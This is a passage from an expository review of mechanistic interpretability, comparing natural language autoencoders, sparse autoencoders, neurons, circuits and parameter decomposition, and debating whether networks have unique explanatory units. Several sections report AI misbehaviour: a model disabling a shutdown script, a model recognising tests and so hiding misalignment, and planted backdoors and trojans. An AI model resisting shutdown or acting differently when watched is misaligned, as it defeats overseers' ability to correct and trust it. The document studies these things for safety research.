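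Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, because thematic and recurring claims are more often true. Removing a true claim also tends to damage the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference is too noisy to determine whether a particular claim is true. These checks all concern claims about the input text, and there is nothing comparable to check claims about the model's reasoning against. As *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out, a description that mentions dogs when the text is a recipe is probably wrong, but nobody can rule out that the model represented dogs. For their most important findings, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned to other evidence, including attribution graphs and the training data.

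### Computations without a description in words

Some of what a network computes may have no faithful description in language. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a hidden backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger, even when other tools can detect it. An NLA also describes one activation at a time and cannot show the geometry of a representation, how information combines across layers, or which algorithm the model uses.

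The Jacobian lens offers some evidence of how much plain-language descriptions might miss. Gurnee and colleagues found that most of a model's features lie outside the part of its activations that the lens can describe. When they suppressed the part it can describe, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but struggled with more complex reasoning. This partly supports the use of plain language, because an auditor looking for plans or deception may care most about the reasoning that words can capture. The lens is also limited mainly to single tokens, so full sentences may describe some of what it leaves out. A structured record could store the rest as numbers or a graph, but readers would again have to understand the original tool's units.

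## The case for keeping several representations

Opponents of a single shared representation argue that interpretability tools produce different kinds of output because people use them for different purposes. A company that monitors live traffic may only need a probe that flags suspicious answers, while a researcher repairing the model needs to know which components produced them. A representation designed for one of these uses would probably leave out something the other needs.

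Philosophers of science call this position explanatory pluralism. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply it to neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* and question the assumption that every network has one true decomposition. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as one step in a larger mechanism, or explain the firing itself through ion channels that open and close. Both accounts describe mechanisms, and neither is more real than the other.

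On this view, feature splitting may not be a defect. When researchers enlarge an SAE's dictionary, one feature often gives way to several narrower ones. If a network has one true set of features, one of these dictionaries must be closer to it. A pluralist can say that the right size depends on the purpose, since a monitor for chemical weapons may need one broad feature and someone erasing knowledge of a single toxin needs a narrow one. (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) looks for a harder case, in which explanations conflict even though they share a goal and a level of detail.)

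### Marr's three levels

The best-known argument for several descriptions comes from David Marr, who studied vision. Marr held that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels: the task it performs, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cash register. Its task is addition. Its algorithm might add decimal digits and carry, as in 89 + 12 = 101, or do the same sum in binary, as 1011001 + 0001100 = 1100101. Its parts might be mechanical or electronic. Knowing that the machine adds doesn't reveal which algorithm it uses, and either algorithm could run on many kinds of hardware.

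He and colleagues also mention grammar. Suppose a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are":

| Level | Description | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | The model makes verbs agree with their subjects | How it finds the subject |
| Algorithm | It locates the subject, identifies its number, and picks the matching verb | Where in the network this happens |
| Implementation | A certain set of neurons encodes the subject's number | What the model uses the number for |

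Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, divide the middle level into two questions: what a network's representations stand for, and what operations it performs on them. Probes and SAEs address the first, and circuit discovery addresses the second.

Behavioural tests help narrow down which algorithm a model uses. After "The keys", a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun would do as well as one that finds the subject, but after "The keys to the cabinet" it would wrongly choose "is". Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers make too little use of such evidence.

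Complete data about the lowest level may not reveal the other two. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) recounts how Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Parts of the chip seemed to respond selectively, like neurons in the sensory cortex, but this did not explain how the chip ran the games. *The Giant Hippocampus* argues that probes and activation patching have the same problem. The criticism fits probes better, because patching changes the network instead of only recording correlations.

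A description can also be right at one level and wrong at another. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that symbolic rules can correctly describe the problem a network solves even if the network only approximates those rules by other means. Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic may be an example, since it uses separate paths for the size and last digit of the answer. If a common form stored only the program for addition, its users might look for a carried digit that the model doesn't have.

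The levels also matter for safety. To study deception, He and colleagues would first define what counts as deception in a model and test which prompts and training data make it more common. They would then ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and whether it always uses the same algorithm to deceive. Finally, they would look for the circuits involved. They observed in 2024 that most research had focused on the last step and neglected the first. An auditor who skips the first step could find a real circuit and still not know how much of the model's deception it accounts for.

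This is a good argument for several levels of description, but it doesn't justify all of the present fragmentation. Two SAEs at adjacent layers describe the network at the same level, and nothing in Marr's scheme requires their features to have unrelated indices. The levels also need to be connected. He et al. expect findings at one level to narrow the possibilities at the others, so someone must work out which neurons hold the algorithm's "number of the subject". Williams et al. cite causal abstraction as a way to relate high-level and low-level descriptions. A pluralist can therefore accept a shared rule for translating between descriptions without accepting a single shared description.

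### Tools that miss different things

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argues on more practical grounds that each tool favours certain kinds of explanation, so none will be best for every problem. He thinks researchers should build a toolbox and study how the tools work together. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues had already complained in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) that researchers normally study techniques in isolation, and they explored interfaces that combine them.

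Casper's own example comes from *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023). The researchers planted 12 trojans, which are hidden links between a trigger and a wrong answer, in an image classifier to test whether interpretability tools could help people discover the triggers. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the classifier answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as elephant skin, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork.

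Casper and colleagues first tried 16 tools that highlight the important parts of an image. Most did not reliably beat a simple edge detector, even on images that contained the trigger. They then tested nine tools, with different strengths, that construct revealing images without examples of the trigger. One, TABOR, looks for triggers confined to a small area, so the researchers had to loosen its settings to find style triggers, which can affect a whole image. Another, SNAFUE, uses natural images because people often find machine-made ones hard to describe. Casper and colleagues report that several tools together worked better than any one alone.

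The size of such a gain depends on whether the tools fail in different places. Suppose two tools each reveal 6 of the 12 triggers. If they miss different triggers, together they reveal all 12, and if they miss the same ones, they still reveal only 6. With independent failures, the expected number is

$$12 \times (1 - 0.5 \times 0.5) = 9$$

A shared representation could reduce this benefit. If it could not represent a visual style, for example, every tool that reported through it would miss the same four triggers.

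The experiment needed no common format for the tools' internal workings, because a person could look at all the pictures. But pictures are already a shared kind of output, and an attribution graph and a paragraph from an NLA are much harder to compare by eye. Casper also points to image recognition, where progress came from combining many separate techniques. Researchers could tell which combinations helped because they shared a benchmark, ImageNet.

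### Pragmatic interpretability and five other programmes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team now chooses tools by their results on particular tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes the team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Researchers start from a safety goal and find a "proxy task", something measurable on today's models that indicates progress towards that goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends "method minimalism", which means trying prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning before anything more complex.

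In one of the team's investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

Other problems require access to the model's internals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than simple steering here. Nanda's team has cut back its SAE research, though it still values SAEs for finding things that nobody thought to look for.

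Since pragmatists compare tools by results, the tools' outputs don't have to match. Barez and colleagues describe an exercise in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to discover it. The teams used different techniques, but the shared task made them comparable. However, a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Nanda's team also accepts that undirected basic research may produce the most important discoveries.

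Pragmatic interpretability is one of six research orientations that Barez and colleagues compare in their survey:

| Orientation | Main aim | Measure of success | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Useful safety interventions without full understanding | Results on proxy tasks | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Complete causal understanding | Faithfulness, and whether explanations predict behaviour | Low | High |
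| Developmental | Explaining how mechanisms form in training | Signals that match the formation of mechanisms | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predicting and controlling behaviour through training | Accurate forecasts and effective interventions | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | Agreement between self-reports and mechanisms | High | Low |
| Automated | Discovery by automated pipelines | Coverage, faithfulness and robustness | Medium | Low |

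No orientation rates highly on both scalability and robustness to deception, although the ratings are the survey's judgements, not measurements. The orientations also need different data. Developmental research tracks a model through checkpoints saved during training, while an attribution graph describes a finished model on one prompt. A format built for such graphs would have nowhere to record when a feature formed.

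Barez and colleagues conclude that no orientation is best for every purpose, and suggest using them together. Researchers can take a hypothesis from a model's account of itself, test it with interventions, and use circuit discovery to explain the mechanism. At each step, someone has to turn one tool's output into a question for the next.

### AI agents as translators

An AI agent might do that translation. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez describes a doctor who asks a medical model whether a patient should have surgery, and then what it considered. A second model, trained to answer questions about activations, reports that hair colour played a part. The doctor replies that hair colour shouldn't matter. The agent then has to decide whether to act on neurons, features or whole layers, choose an editing method, and check for side effects.

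The agent would choose tools to suit the hypothesis. It might use SAEs or probes to study a single property, circuit tracing to follow a flow of information, and transcoders to study an MLP's computation. It would also design tests. For example, if it were unclear whether a neuron responds to old age or to medical risk in general, the agent could compare a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few.

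Reliable agents would remove much of the case for a standard. Writing and maintaining a separate adapter for every pair of tool and architecture is a heavy burden for people, but an agent could write only the few one investigation needs and discard them afterwards.

However, Barez is setting out a research agenda, not a finished system, and the plan includes shared forms. It would encode signals from different levels and layers into a "shared representation layer" so that one decoder could decode them all. It would also store corrections as question-and-answer pairs, which 20 experts working separately could later combine. So the plan still needs shared forms even with agents, though agents might make those forms easier for researchers to change.

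An agent's translations are also hard to check. In the hair-colour example, the system edits the medical model until the second model answers "no" when asked whether hair colour matters. It then verifies the edit by asking the second model again on test cases. The edit could pass this check by hiding the information from the second model without removing its influence. A better test would be to change the hair colour in otherwise identical records and compare the recommendations. Barez and colleagues also warn that an automated explainer can repeat the same error across everything it analyses. It is still unclear how much today's agents gain from interpretability tools.

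### The cost of standardising early, and of waiting

A standard adopted now could entrench ideas that researchers are about to replace. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, the mathematics of combining symmetries. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm using representation theory. The next year Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, subsets that divide up a group. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both accounts were incomplete and offered a framework covering both. A format designed around the first explanation would have had to be revised twice in two years, even though these networks are much simpler than language models.

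Model architectures are changing as well. Many recent models replace each MLP with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. A patch at one layer can change which experts the later layers use, so the measured effect can combine the effect of the patched value with the effect of using different experts. Diffusion language models fill in several tokens at a time, so a graph that ends in the logit for a single next token doesn't directly apply to them.

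Supporters of a common form reply that separate results don't accumulate while the field waits. Barez, whose agents are meant to work with many tools, complains that each interpretability study "stands alone". The group-operations case partly supports this reply. All three explanations concerned the same kind of network and used the language of group theory, which made it much easier to see how the third covered the other two.

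*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) suggests a shared measure of simplicity, so that researchers could compare explanations by how accurate and how simple they are. Counting parts would not be enough if the explanations used different kinds of parts. Suppose one explanation predicts 90% of a model's answers with 20 attention heads and another predicts 85% with 40 SAE features. The first is more accurate, but it may not be simpler, because a single head may do more than many features. The paper acknowledges that how to define simplicity is still an open question.

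Pluralists could accept shared tests more easily than shared units. Barez and colleagues propose judging all methods on five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Each tool would keep its own form of explanation. However, researchers have not yet turned these dimensions into common benchmarks, and they disagree about which should count most.

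## Does a network have one correct set of units?

Whether pluralists are right to resist shared units depends partly on whether networks have natural units. If a network has them, good tools should converge on them and researchers can discover a common vocabulary. Chemists in different countries arrived at the same elements this way, because matter comes in those kinds. Otherwise researchers can adopt a common vocabulary only by agreement, as map-makers did with the prime meridian, where Paris would have worked as well as Greenwich. Another group may then have equally good reasons to choose different units.

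A reasonable test is whether different methods and research teams find the same units across training runs, and whether those units can be used to predict the effects of intervening on the network.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

The clearest evidence against a single answer comes from networks small enough to search exhaustively. For *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and their co-authors trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR needs intermediate steps, and there is more than one way to choose them:

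| A | B | A or B | Not both | A only | B only | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm computes "A or B" and "not both", then checks that both are true. Another computes "A only" and "B only", then checks that at least one is true.

The researchers first worked from the network to the algorithm. They deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still got every answer right. They then found about 536 ways per circuit to read its neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 in all. Next they worked from the algorithm to the network, searching for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate steps of the two algorithms above. Interchange interventions worked perfectly for 159 placements of these steps, including some for each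 algorithm. So the researchers could not tell from a perfect score which algorithm the network used or where it ran.

Wider networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one reading. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't reduce the list to one. But training a network on more logic gates at once, from one up to four, lowered the counts. Language models are far wider than these networks and also do far more tasks, so nobody knows whether they would have more explanations or fewer.

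XOR is also an easy test because it has only four possible inputs. To test more varied inputs, the researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. More varied inputs evidently don't remove the problem, although those layers had only three neurons each and the task still had only two answers.

### Different circuits with the same mechanism

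A long list of circuits is less worrying if they are all partial views of one mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D and later repeats A B C, and the model has to continue with D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by token frequency and added a mixed control. For each of the five conditions, they ran a circuit discovery algorithm three times on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

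The circuits for rare tokens were larger than the others and had different edges. But the edges that appeared for only one band also helped on the other bands, and a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The internal representations for different bands were also interchangeable, and even repeated runs on the same band gave different circuits. Without these results, someone comparing the diagrams would probably conclude that the model copies rare tokens in a special way.

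Redundancy would explain this, because if two paths through the network are each sufficient, the algorithm can delete either one, and tiny differences in the inputs may determine which. The result probably isn't due to an insensitive test. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers that copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the same procedure detected the difference. On the copying task, however, the procedure could miss advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It could also miss differences between features inside a component, because the circuits connect whole attention heads and MLPs.

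The scoring method can hide how incomplete a circuit is. Suppose a head sends its output to three later components and the circuit includes only one of those connections. Many studies keep all three when they test the circuit, because the head is in it. In this experiment, that practice raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A shared library of circuits would have to record which connections each test kept.

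The dispute over networks that learn group operations may be a similar case. Explanations based on representation theory and on cosets can both fit a simplified example, addition on a clock with six hours numbered 0 to 5. The representation-theory explanation treats each number as a rotation of 60 degrees per hour. For 4 + 5, the rotations add up to 240 + 300 = 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, or 3.

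In an account based on cosets, the network sorts the numbers into classes. Since 4 is even and 5 is odd, the answer must be odd. Dividing by 3 leaves remainders of 1 for 4 and 2 for 5, so the answer must be divisible by 3. The only odd number on the clock that is divisible by 3 is 3 itself.

Both accounts predict every answer, so only evidence from inside the network can distinguish them. Lan and colleagues recount a published dispute in which a third analysis eventually covered both accounts, so some networks may seem to have several correct accounts only because the analysis is unfinished.

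### Dictionaries that depend on how researchers train them

SAEs raise the question of uniqueness in a different form, because their units come from a second training process. Suppose a model represents objects that each have one of ten colours and one of ten shapes. One dictionary could use 20 features, with two active for each object, such as "red" and "square". Another could use 100 features, one for each combination, with only one active for each object. Both reconstruct the activations exactly.

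The sparsity penalty is lower for the larger dictionary. If colour and shape are perpendicular directions of length 1, the penalty for a red square is 1 + 1 = 2 in the smaller dictionary. The larger one stores the sum of the two directions as a single direction, so its penalty is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$. An SAE with room for 100 features would therefore tend to learn "red square", even if every later part of the model uses colour and shape separately. A smaller SAE would have to learn the attributes.

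Fixing the number of active features doesn't solve this. As *Methodological disaster zone* points out, an SAE's features are not uniquely determined even when reconstruction is perfect and sparsity is fixed. In two dimensions, for example,

$$(3, 1) = 3\,(1, 0) + 1\,(0, 1) = 2\,(1, 1) + 1\,(1, -1)$$

and both versions use two features. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues for the same conclusion about SAEs in practice, that their features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity.

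Some researchers think the problem is the idea of a dictionary rather than how it is trained. A model might represent an elephant through attributes such as size and colour, while some of the model's circuits also respond to the elephant direction as a whole. A dictionary of attributes would then leave out a direction that the model uses, a dictionary of animals would leave out the attributes, and one with both would count the same information twice. If so, there is no correct dictionary for a better loss function to find.

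The space that features occupy seems to survive retraining. Hu and colleagues describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which individual features were unstable across independently trained SAEs, but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. A shared record could therefore store the subspace and treat any set of directions within it as a choice of coordinates.

Independently trained networks show something similar. Henry (2026), in *The Weights Already Know*, trained 1,569 MLPs and compared pairs that had learned the same task from different random seeds. Their activation directions overlapped no more than expected by chance, but fitting a rotation to align the two networks raised the overlap in early layers to 0.99. The number of significant dimensions in the first layer depended on the task rather than the seed, and was exactly $C - 1$ in all 240 networks that learned a task with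 $C$ classes.

This result doesn't show whether individual neurons correspond. Renumbering a network's neurons is one kind of rotation, so the 0.99 could mean that each neuron has a counterpart in the other network under a different number, or only that the two networks share a space. Both networks are also plain classifiers, without attention or a residual stream.

### Features that change with a synonym

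If features are a network's real vocabulary, rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should leave most of them active. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, checked this for SAEs and transcoders in five model families. They compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording, using the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. If ten of the 20 stay the same, the overlap is 10/30 ≈ 0.33. The table gives averages over all layers for four of the nine combinations they tested:

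| Model and tool | One word replaced by a synonym | All content words replaced | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

For GPT-2's SAE, an overlap of 0.37 means that swapping one word for a synonym changed about nine of the top 20 features. In one example, a sentence about cultivating a pathogen activated features for that meaning, but a reworded version activated features about workplace culture. The SAE was more stable than the transcoder in Gemma 2 but less stable in GPT-2.

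Ladner and Althoff searched for rewordings that do damage, so these figures are little evidence about typical ones. GPT-2's next-token prediction also changed for 21% of the single-synonym edits, and a faithful dictionary should show a difference in those cases.

To separate the tool's errors from the model's, they also measured how far an SAE can depart from the activations it reconstructs. They call the SAE $\delta$-equivalent to the model if

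$$\lVert h - \mathrm{SAE}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta$$

for every activation $h$ in a region around the original sentence. The left side is the largest error on any coordinate. If a search finds an error of 0.6 and a verifier proves that none exceeds 0.9, the worst case lies between those two values. In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the growing gap isn't just a weakness of the verifier. (The verifier can't yet handle a whole language model, so it treats each layer separately.)

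Retraining the layer-6 SAE to reduce its worst-case error lowered the proved limit by about 90%. It also cut the average number of active features by 81%, from about 73 (inferred from the percentage) to 13.9. The model and the site were the same, so the difference in the number of units came from the training method. Even after retraining, the verifier could guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 features would stay active under rewording.

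### The return to neurons

Neurons are an obvious choice of unit because they are already part of the model. Researchers largely gave up on them because many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. One neuron in an early image classifier, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A 2023 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation for these mixed responses was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to separate those features.

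Several results from 2026 reopen the question. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted how many units Llama 3.1 8B needs to make verbs agree with their subjects, for example to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". They ranked units by estimated effect, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the rest to their average values. About 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons (0.04%) were enough to preserve its preference for the correct verb almost completely, and removing those neurons almost completely destroyed it. Circuits built from SAE features were no smaller.

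Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output, a residual stream vector with arbitrary axes, instead of the hidden units inside the MLP. That choice alone made circuits about 100 times as large. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by using a more accurate method to estimate each unit's effect. They also used small groups of neurons to reproduce the city-to-state-to-capital circuit that others had found with a cross-layer transcoder, and could steer the model's answer by changing those groups.

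A small circuit could still consist of neurons that nobody can interpret. Nick Cammarata, who helped find the circuit that first made superposition persuasive, now thinks the field misread it. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles because each may do something different.

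In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. He also thinks that much of what looked like a random mixture comes from neurons branching out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

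The 90% is a rough estimate from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns against relying on it too heavily. It depends on the minimum activation strength that counts and on what counts as one job. Counting poles also raises the figure, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one for each sign, counts as two clean poles.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report more measurements from a model whose MLPs are divided into experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these MLPs raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. That comparison used random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a related subject. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

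All of that sparsity evidence came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which is still much more than the 7.8% in the expert-based model. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed per token rose about twentyfold, from roughly 14,000 to roughly 287,000 based on the models' published layer sizes. Even if the neurons were readable, someone would have to read hundreds of thousands of them for each token in the largest model, although a circuit for one narrow behaviour can be far smaller.

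### One neuron, one output

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic fellows programme, 2026) looks at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have little in common, but the neuron adds the token "John" in both cases. An automated description based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

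By this standard, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This is compatible with the evidence that concept directions turn as they pass through the network. A direction turns because later modules add to it, and each contribution can keep its own meaning while the total changes.

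Reading a neuron's output with the Jacobian lens could miss contributions whose meaning doesn't fit in one token, because the lens mostly recognises concepts that do. The results also confirm part of the older objection, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can interpret them individually even though no single neuron holds the fact.

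### What neurons would save, and what they leave out

Using neurons as a shared vocabulary would require no training. Everyone who downloads Llama gets the same neuron 2760 in layer 28. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, because they are the model's own computation, not a copy of it.

Fine-tuned models usually keep the base model's neuron numbering as well. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model directly with the same neuron in its base model. Others have trained crosscoders to make this comparison. The paper also reports that neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually not as well as trained classifiers. Such neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

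This saving applies only to the model and models derived from it. A model trained from another seed has its neurons in a different order, so two laboratories with separately trained models still need a way to match them. MLP neurons also don't cover attention. And because most facts and concepts involve many neurons, researchers have to decide how to group them, which brings back some of the choice that using neurons was supposed to remove.

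The residual stream and the MLPs may need different units. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects networks near full capacity to compress features in the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not in the MLP neurons, where overlapping features would create too much noise. If that is correct, SAEs may suit the residual stream while neurons suit the MLPs, and using a single list of units for the whole network would be a mistake.

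### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition is a rival to both neurons and dictionaries. Instead of splitting up activations, it splits each weight matrix into simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece reads the input along the direction $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and the model should need only a few of them for any one input. In principle, this avoids an SAE's reconstruction error, and the method applies to attention matrices as well as MLP matrices.

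A small example shows how this selects units:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

If every input is a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1), each input needs only one piece. The second piece gives zero for (1, 1), and the first gives zero for (1, −1). Splitting the matrix into its two columns would be worse, because each of these inputs would need both pieces.

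But if the inputs were always multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the columns would be the better units, because each input would need only one. The weights are the same in both cases, so the units that parameter decomposition finds depend on the inputs as well as the weights, and researchers who use different text could get different units. This may be reasonable, because what counts as a mechanism plausibly depends on what the network has to process. Researchers who want a shared set of units would then also need to agree on a set of inputs.

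So far the method gives some indirect support to the neuron camp. Linsefors notes that VPD, a version of it from Cammarata's company Goodfire, finds fewer active pieces in MLPs than there are neurons. If the MLPs held many more features than neurons, one would expect more pieces. But the smaller count doesn't mean that each piece is a neuron, since one piece can draw on several neurons.

### Testing explanations against random networks

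Another response is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. If someone tests 20 directions in each of 12 layers at the usual 5% threshold, about 12 of the 240 will pass even when there is nothing to find.

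A probe can beat chance even on a network with random weights, because such a network still carries information about its input forward. Suppose a probe for positive and negative reviews is right 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If the same kind of probe averages 70% on copies of the model with random weights, training accounts for only 8 of the 28 points above chance. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes, SAEs, circuit discovery and causal abstraction have all given plausible explanations of random networks.

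Researchers can also use narrower controls. They can reset one block of the network to test whether a finding depends on that block, or examine a checkpoint from partway through training to see whether the structure had already formed. An estimate like Cammarata's 90% would be more informative if the same people, using the same tools, also made one for an untrained copy of the same model.

Passing such a control shows that training produced the structure. It doesn't show that the explanation is the only one, so the proposal also asks researchers to state exactly what an explanation is supposed to predict. They choose a set of permitted explanations $\mathcal{E}$, a distribution $\mu$ of questions about the network, and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. The expected error of an explanation $e$ is then

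$$R(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(e(q),\, f(q))\big]$$

where $f(q)$ is the network's true answer to question $q$. If two incompatible explanations have the same lowest error, the questions can't decide between them. For XOR, questions about outputs alone leave every correct algorithm tied.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of such ties. With probes and SAEs, the main cause is underspecification, where many explanations fit limited data equally well. Stricter limits on $\mathcal{E}$ can help. Causal methods suffer mainly from overdetermination, where the network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient, so researchers need more targeted interventions, such as disabling two paths together. The copying circuits look overdetermined, and preferring smaller circuits would have hidden this.

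Ties may also be harmless. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different basic quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists teach both. Two equally good explanations are no problem for someone who only wants to predict or control a model, and some of the field's priorities have moved towards such practical goals. Anthropic's team long aimed to decompose whole networks into interpretable components, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has turned towards research likely to help safety work within about 18 months. Uniqueness matters more to people who want to combine findings from different laboratories, because they have to know whether two different descriptions conflict.

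### Experiments that could settle the question

Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against other levels of description and across networks. Existing methods are good enough to begin this testing.

One experiment would take two language models trained from different seeds and run them on the same text. Researchers would find the best one-to-one pairing of the models' neurons and, separately, the best rotation between their activations, then test both mappings on new text and on pairs of untrained models. If the pairing works almost as well as the rotation, the two networks have learned the same neurons. If only the rotation works, they share a space whose axes are arbitrary. Swapping matched activations from one model into the other would test whether the correspondence also holds for the computation.

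A second experiment would compare how well neurons, SAE features and weight pieces predict the effects of interventions, using the same number of units of each kind. The interventions would not have been used to select the units, and some would involve unfamiliar kinds of text. Arora and colleagues have made a similar comparison, but it covers a narrow grammatical task and tests whether circuits preserve a behaviour. If one kind of unit consistently predicted best across tasks, that would be strong evidence for natural units of that kind. If the best kind changed with the task, or if neurons did best in MLPs and SAE features did best in the residual stream, the results would favour the pluralists' view.

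When explanations still tie, researchers could first use Sun and Toneva's measure of interpretive equivalence, or the transfer tests used on the copying circuits, to remove those that differ only in appearance. They could then search for an input or intervention on which the remaining explanations make different predictions, and test it.

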